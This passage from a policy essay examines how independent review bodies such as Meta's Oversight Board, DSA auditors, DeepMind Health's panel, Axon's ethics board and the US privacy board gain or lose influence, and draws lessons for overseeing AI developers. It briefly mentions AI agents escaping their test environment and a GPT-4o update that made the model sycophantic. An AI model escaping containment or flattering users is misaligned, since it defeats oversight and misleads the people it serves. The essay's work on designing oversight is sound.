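| Meta reports that it has done the work, without published proof | 47 | 15 per cent |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15 per cent |
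| Meta left out or reworded the recommendation | 26 | 8 per cent |

An outsider could therefore confirm at least partial implementation for about a third. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure than the Board's, stating that by the end of 2025 the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of 326 recommendations. Someone who saw only that figure could easily assume Meta had made changes that it had only promised to look into.

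Some of the proven changes are substantial. Meta began labelling AI-made images and video after a Board recommendation, and users saw labelled posts on Facebook more than 360 million times over 29 days in October 2024. Meta also ended its blanket removal of posts that called certain people "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr".

The Board reports minority views in its decisions without naming the members who hold them. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the indefinite ban with a proper penalty. A minority wanted to add conditions for Trump's return, such as an end to unfounded claims of election fraud, but these were not part of the ruling, so they did not bind Facebook. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out that neither the majority nor the minority had signed its view.

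The same blog post dismissed the Board's Trump decision as "little more than a glorified law review article". A founding member conceded in Just Security that Meta had chosen many of the first members, though the Board now recruits its own. The Board also decides only a small fraction of the cases it receives. In 2024 it received 558,235 cases, nearly all of them user appeals, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600.

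The most serious complaint is that Meta can bypass the Board when the stakes are high. In January 2025 the company ended outside fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board responded in April with 17 recommendations. The new rules were already in force by then.

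Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice before expanding Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, to other countries. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the Board listed conditions under which Meta should leave a country out or wait, such as armed conflict or an approaching election, but did not tell it to stop the expansion. Later in 2026, Meta started a test in Latin America and made clear that it intended the notes to eventually replace fact-checkers there, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America*. The test may be consistent with the Board's advice, but only Meta decides whether it is.

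An AI review body could likewise end up with binding power over only narrow decisions. A developer might agree to follow its rulings on whether one version of a model may have one new tool, but treat its findings on how the developer trains all its models as advice.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives large platforms a stricter duty to respond to audit findings. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor rates compliance with each legal obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends improvements wherever the rating is less than "positive". Within a month, the platform must adopt an implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and set out any alternative measures it has taken, according to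 the text of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

Platforms published the first audits in late 2024, and every one except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, has compared the first two rounds:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
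|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Positive with comments | 17 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Negative | 11 per cent | 6 per cent |

In the second round, 19 services still received a negative opinion overall. Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received none because so many of their obligations were under investigation. The overall opinions look much worse than the individual ratings because a single negative rating makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 60 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently, it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding a negative opinion. Readers can therefore hardly tell a careless platform from a careful one by its overall opinion.

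The individual ratings are also open to doubt. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors did little testing and mostly checked whether platforms had followed a procedure for assessing risks, not whether they had found the right risks. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY used Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them, and a platform is unlikely to fail a test based on its own definitions. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold began at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned.

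Many auditors also decline to judge any obligation that the European Commission is investigating, arguing that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act and notes that these are the obligations where an audit would be most useful. The practice also removes the platform's duty to respond, since an auditor who gives no opinion makes no recommendation. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the practice was still common in the third round. Deloitte, for instance, left out seven risks at the online shop Shein.

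X, formerly Twitter, found another way around its audit. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the convention and gave X negative ratings on managing risks to society while the Commission was investigating the same subject. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, explaining that the Commission might reach a different view. That explanation met X's duty to answer the audit. X then hired a new auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation.

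FTI still had clients, however. In the 2026 round it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to check every visitor's age. It also found that the Chinese marketplace AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough. Pornhub argues publicly that age checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites, so readers can compare its argument with FTI's rejection of it. But unless the Commission stepped in, a third refusal would have much the same result as the second.

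The NTSB would have handled X's refusal differently, because NTSB recommendations stay open until the board itself closes them. Likewise, an AI developer should not be able to clear unanswered findings by changing auditors.

### Whether outside testing changes AI companies

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and previously led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen made the argument in an interview quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), pointing to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

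Most recipients do what the NTSB asks, which is consistent with Bogen's argument because the NTSB has several of the tools that Bogen has in mind. It can demand evidence by law, it reports to Congress, and the FAA can turn its advice into a binding rule. An AI evaluator working under contract has none of these.

Publishing a finding is sometimes enough to make a company act. OpenAI widened its monitoring of internal AI agents after a critical METR report in October 2026, and Anthropic corrected parts of its risk reports after METR's reviews. But both companies had agreed to give METR access, and neither case shows what would happen if a company thought the evaluator was wrong and the repair was expensive.

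Evelyn Aswad, who has co-chaired Meta's Oversight Board, took up the same problem in October in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026). She asks what the subtitle calls "inconvenient questions" about Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators, chiefly whether it will create meaningful oversight.

The Board's history suggests asking whether Anthropic must answer each finding by a certain date, who decides that a repair is complete, and whether the company can make its largest decisions without first consulting an evaluator. Anthropic's published terms deal mostly with what evaluators may see and publish, which is necessary but leaves these questions largely open.

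Developers could settle the first two without waiting for a law. A contract could give the company 30 days to answer every finding and every dissent, and let only the evaluator close an item. The board committees that the White House accord requires already provide somewhere to escalate. The signatories' minimum standards for internal controls could include a public count of open findings and how long they have been open.

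### Power to stop a system

A company that has 30 days to reply to a finding can keep running a dangerous system in the meantime. AI agents can do a lot of harm within hours, so there is a case for letting the reviewer switch the system off.

Findings would be less reliable if they could trigger a shutdown. A company that would argue with its auditor over an awkward headline will, when facing a shutdown, also bring lawyers, show the auditor as little as it can and press for a milder one next time. The auditor will be more nervous too, since hospitals and businesses may depend on the system. The European platform auditors cannot halt anything, yet many of them stay silent on the obligations where the Commission might impose a fine. Albert suspects that they fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

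Suppose a reviewer is 40 per cent sure that a system has a serious fault. If a finding is only published, the reviewer can report that estimate. But if a finding stops the product, the reviewer may wait until they are 90 per cent sure, and nobody else hears about the problem in the meantime.

Aviation deals with this by separating the two jobs. The NTSB works out what went wrong, and the FAA decides whether aircraft may fly. The NTSB can be blunt partly because its reports don't ground aircraft by themselves. But the regulator may then fail to act. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the type could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed its software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three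 days later, after most other countries had done so.

A short emergency pause might be a workable compromise, because early evidence may well justify stopping a system for a few days but will rarely justify stopping it for months. Suppose a pause costs $10 million a day and the feared accident would cost $2 billion. A three-day pause costs $30 million, so it is worth ordering if it has more than a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing the accident. A 90-day pause costs $900 million, so it would need more than a 45 per cent chance.

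The reviewer could have the power to order a short pause on grounds agreed in advance, such as agents escaping their test environment. Only a regulator could extend the pause, after hearing from the company and reading any dissent from the reviewer's team. In the EU, the European Commission could be that regulator, since the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, the bills that would settle who may halt a model have not passed.

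Often the pause need not stop the whole service. The company could remove one tool or return to the previous version, as OpenAI did within days when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. If the regulator does not act within the three days, the pause should end. Otherwise a busy regulator could turn every short pause into a long one, and reviewers would soon be afraid to order any.

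## How a review body survives for years

Publishing bad news or ordering a pause gives somebody a reason to get rid of the reviewer. Opponents can usually stop a review body from working without abolishing it, by cutting off its funding, leaving its seats empty, or moving the system it oversees to another part of the company.

### Six protections

- A charter. This public document sets out what the body may examine and publish, how long it will exist and who can change the rules. It is worth little if the company can rewrite it alone.
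- Secure money. In 1995 the US Congress closed its own advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, by ending its funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. An endowment is safer, and Meta's Oversight Board is paid from a trust whose money Meta cannot take back.
- Staggered terms. Members leave one at a time, so a new chief executive or president cannot replace them all at once.
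- Limits on removal. Nobody can dismiss a member over an unwelcome conclusion.
- Its own staff and archive. New members can then find out what their predecessors worried about without asking the company.
- A succession rule. If another owner takes over the system, the review continues.

Staggered terms do more to keep one president from controlling a panel when the panel is larger. Suppose one seat opens each year and a new president fills every vacancy for four years. The president's appointees would have a majority of a five-member panel after three appointments and of a seven-member panel after four, but would never have a majority of a nine-member panel. However, members of the nine-member panel would serve nine-year terms, and someone whose technical knowledge is nine years old may not be much use in reviewing AI.

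### DeepMind Health's reviewers

When DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, opened a health unit in 2016, it also announced a panel of nine outside reviewers. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, describes its unusual freedom in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements, chose their own topics and had a budget for outside experts. They had to publish a report every year, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote.

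They used this freedom to hire a security firm to examine Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to kidney injuries, and published the firm's findings in full, including a few minor flaws. They also commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of patient data from the Royal Free hospital in London. The lawyers thought DeepMind had stayed within the law. The data protection regulator later faulted the hospital.

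By June 2018 the panel was planning for its future. In its second annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) warned that unpaid members and ad hoc selection would not work for much longer. The panel and DeepMind agreed on a fee of £6,157 a year and a joint committee to nominate new reviewers, though DeepMind's head of applied AI kept the final decision. Huppert was stepping down under a term limit that the reviewers had set themselves, and three new members had just been chosen.

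The panel ended five months later. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would move to Google. They promised to honour DeepMind's commitments to hospitals but did not mention the reviewers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a structure for a British company and was unlikely to suit a global effort. Huppert writes that neither Google's health division nor DeepMind's research side has used an equivalent since.

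The reorganisation may not have been the only reason. Techzine, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the reviewers and DeepMind had disagreed about access to information, whether recommendations should bind the company, and how independent DeepMind was from Google.

DeepMind Health's review panel had no rule for what would happen if another company took over the product. DeepMind Health's promises did not bind the company that did so, and the reviewers had signed only individual pledges. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, discusses setting up such a board as a separate legal entity with a contract. A contract could require any new owner to keep the reviewers for at least a year and let them publish a final report.

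Because the panel's members had signed no confidentiality agreements, they could speak freely, but they could not learn about sensitive plans at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is presumably where executives discussed moving the health unit. The panel's archive was also vulnerable, because its 2018 report linked to many of its supporting documents on Google's cloud storage. Anyone can rent space there, but a review body should keep a copy somewhere that the company and its owner do not run.

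### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's external advisory council on AI lasted nine days. Walker (2019) announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, which said the council would advise the company on questions such as facial recognition. According to Time, within a week one of the eight members had declined the invitation and Google employees were petitioning against another. Google ended the council on 4 April.

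Google had chosen the council's members itself, and critics had no accepted way to challenge one member without attacking the whole council. An outside nominating committee could have heard objections before Google announced the members. A charter with a fixed first term would also have made it harder to close the council over one disputed seat, though employees might still have refused to accept it.

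The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted about three years and had some influence. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, according to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, still announced plans to put such drones in schools. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as the company's operating principles required.

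Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned within days. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one supporter apparently left too. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had joined to influence the company and had done so for a time.

Axon paused the drone project at about the same time as the resignations, so public pressure may have worked where the board's vote had not. But members can use resignation as pressure only once. Schuett and colleagues note that the company's next ethics body gives feedback on a limited number of products. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

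Axon's board had a right to be consulted but no remedy when the company ignored it. A contract could have barred Axon from announcing a product of this kind until the board had published its advice and any dissents. Smith could still have announced the product, but the public would have known about the 8 to 4 vote first.

### The US privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board about two decades ago to check whether intelligence agencies were violating people's rights. Its members can read classified files. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, the minimum for official decisions. It has repeatedly fallen below that number. The Federation of American Scientists described an earlier period when the board existed only on paper because its seats were empty. In 2017 members hurried to finish several classified reports before departures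 cost them their quorum again, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

In January 2025 the White House told the three Democrats on the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign or be fired. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the board could no longer start inquiries or finalise policy recommendations. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the board could not publish its report on facial recognition at airports after working on it for several years.

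The board still issued other reports. In April 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant and sweeps up some Americans' messages too, the board's staff published a report that largely praised the programme. They did so under a policy for working without a quorum that the full board had adopted in 2024. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called it a "BethCLOB report". The staff may well have been right about the programme's value, but readers could infer nothing from the lack of a dissent, because the board had no other member to write one.

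The board's founding law does not limit the president's power to dismiss its members. LeBlanc and a colleague, Edward Felten, sued and won in a lower court, but in July 2025 the D.C. Circuit appeals court put that ruling on hold. The court explained in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must restrict removal in clear words. Courts sometimes infer a restriction for bodies that decide legal cases, but this board only analyses and advises. The two were still fighting the case in November 2026, when their lawyer argued that later changes to the law showed Congress wanted the board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

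### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for AI reviewers

Explicit legal protection against dismissal might not have saved them. The law allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired two of them in March 2025 without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional.

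The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf must be removable at will. The commission exercises that power when it writes binding rules, judges violations and sues companies. The Court also overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from removal at will.

A federal AI review body would therefore have to give up some power to protect its members from dismissal. If it could fine developers or extend a shutdown, the president could probably dismiss its members for an awkward finding. A body that only investigated and reported might be safer, since the Court mentioned that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate, but the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. On the same day, it upheld the protection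 of the Federal Reserve's governors, but relied on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not have.

Counting on that exception would be risky. The Election Assistance Commission mainly gives states guidance on running elections. Days after the ruling, the White House fired its two Democratic members and the last Republican resigned, leaving the commission with no members. An official cited the *Slaughter* decision as authority, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. Trump had already dismissed Alvin Brown in May 2025 as vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates and makes recommendations.

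Congress could instead put AI reviewers in the legislative branch. The head of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove cannot be given power to enforce the law, so this arrangement would suit a reviewer who finds facts and leaves shutdowns to a regulator. The reviewer would be safer from the president than from Congress, which defunded its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

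The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other options that Congress still has, including requiring a quorum or a supermajority with at least one minority-party member. These rules restrain agencies that might do harm by acting, but a watchdog is more likely to do harm by keeping quiet. A quorum rule makes a watchdog easier to silence, because a president only has to leave enough seats empty.

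A better rule would let the remaining members and staff publish evidence and test results at any time, but require a quorum to issue a verdict. The first page would show how many members had endorsed the report and how many seats were vacant.

The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it does not apply to state agencies or private evaluators. This is an argument against relying only on one federal body.

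### The standing bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI

Oversight bodies inside AI companies have to withstand pressure from shareholders and directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

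The trustees' power comes from the company's charter, so a new chief executive cannot simply close the trust as Google closed its council. But under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's move to the stock market in autumn 2026 makes this clause more important, because investors who bought shares for profit may see the trust as an obstacle.

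The trust is also not really a reviewer. It picks directors, advises Anthropic, and can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The public mostly hears about it when Anthropic announces a new trustee or director.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, since it can delay or stop a model's release. The board created it in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

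When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that its Safety and Security Committee would keep its power to halt a release. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on that board, although the committee's other members sat on both boards at the time. No outside authority required DeepMind to keep its reviewers through a reorganisation.

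Neither body routinely publishes its votes or minutes, and neither is known to have published a dissent. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't know whether a trustee or committee member has objected to something important. Each body could publish a yearly list of its main decisions with the vote count for each, which would reveal few commercial secrets.

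Under the White House accord, each company that signed also needs an independent board committee to hear from its external auditor. OpenAI's committee looks like a natural choice. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so Anthropic will need a different group, and the trust might not see the auditor's reports unless the company decides to share them.

### When a review body should end

The protections that help a review body survive can also keep a bad reviewer in place. In 2012, an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament after the Fukushima disaster concluded that the nuclear regulator had been captured by the companies it regulated. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the industry for much of its expertise. A body that reviews AI systems could be captured in a similar way, even without taking money from developers, if everything it knew about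 their systems came from their engineers.

An expiry date forces somebody to ask whether a review body still works. When Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2024, before it was due to expire, it extended the law for two years and added limits on how the FBI could use the data. But an expiry date also lets opponents close a useful review body by doing nothing. A charter could instead require an outside evaluation every five years and let the body continue automatically unless a public vote, with reasons given, closed it. Opponents could then no longer close the body by stalling, and critics would still have a regular chance to make their case.

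Outside evaluators should look at what the review body missed. They could take every serious incident from the past five years and check whether the body had examined the safeguard that failed, what it concluded and whether anyone dissented. They could also rerun a sample of its tests. Someone would then need to check whether their findings were acted on. In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency advised Japan to clarify the roles of its nuclear regulators, but Japan did not replace its main regulator until 2012, after the Fukushima accident.

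Competition between reviewers can expose a captured one sooner, provided that developers do not choose their own reviewer. Two public bodies could divide the developers between them and exchange a few every three years. Each would then receive the other's files on the exchanged developers and have a good reason to look for mistakes in them. The main obstacle is the shortage of skilled evaluators.
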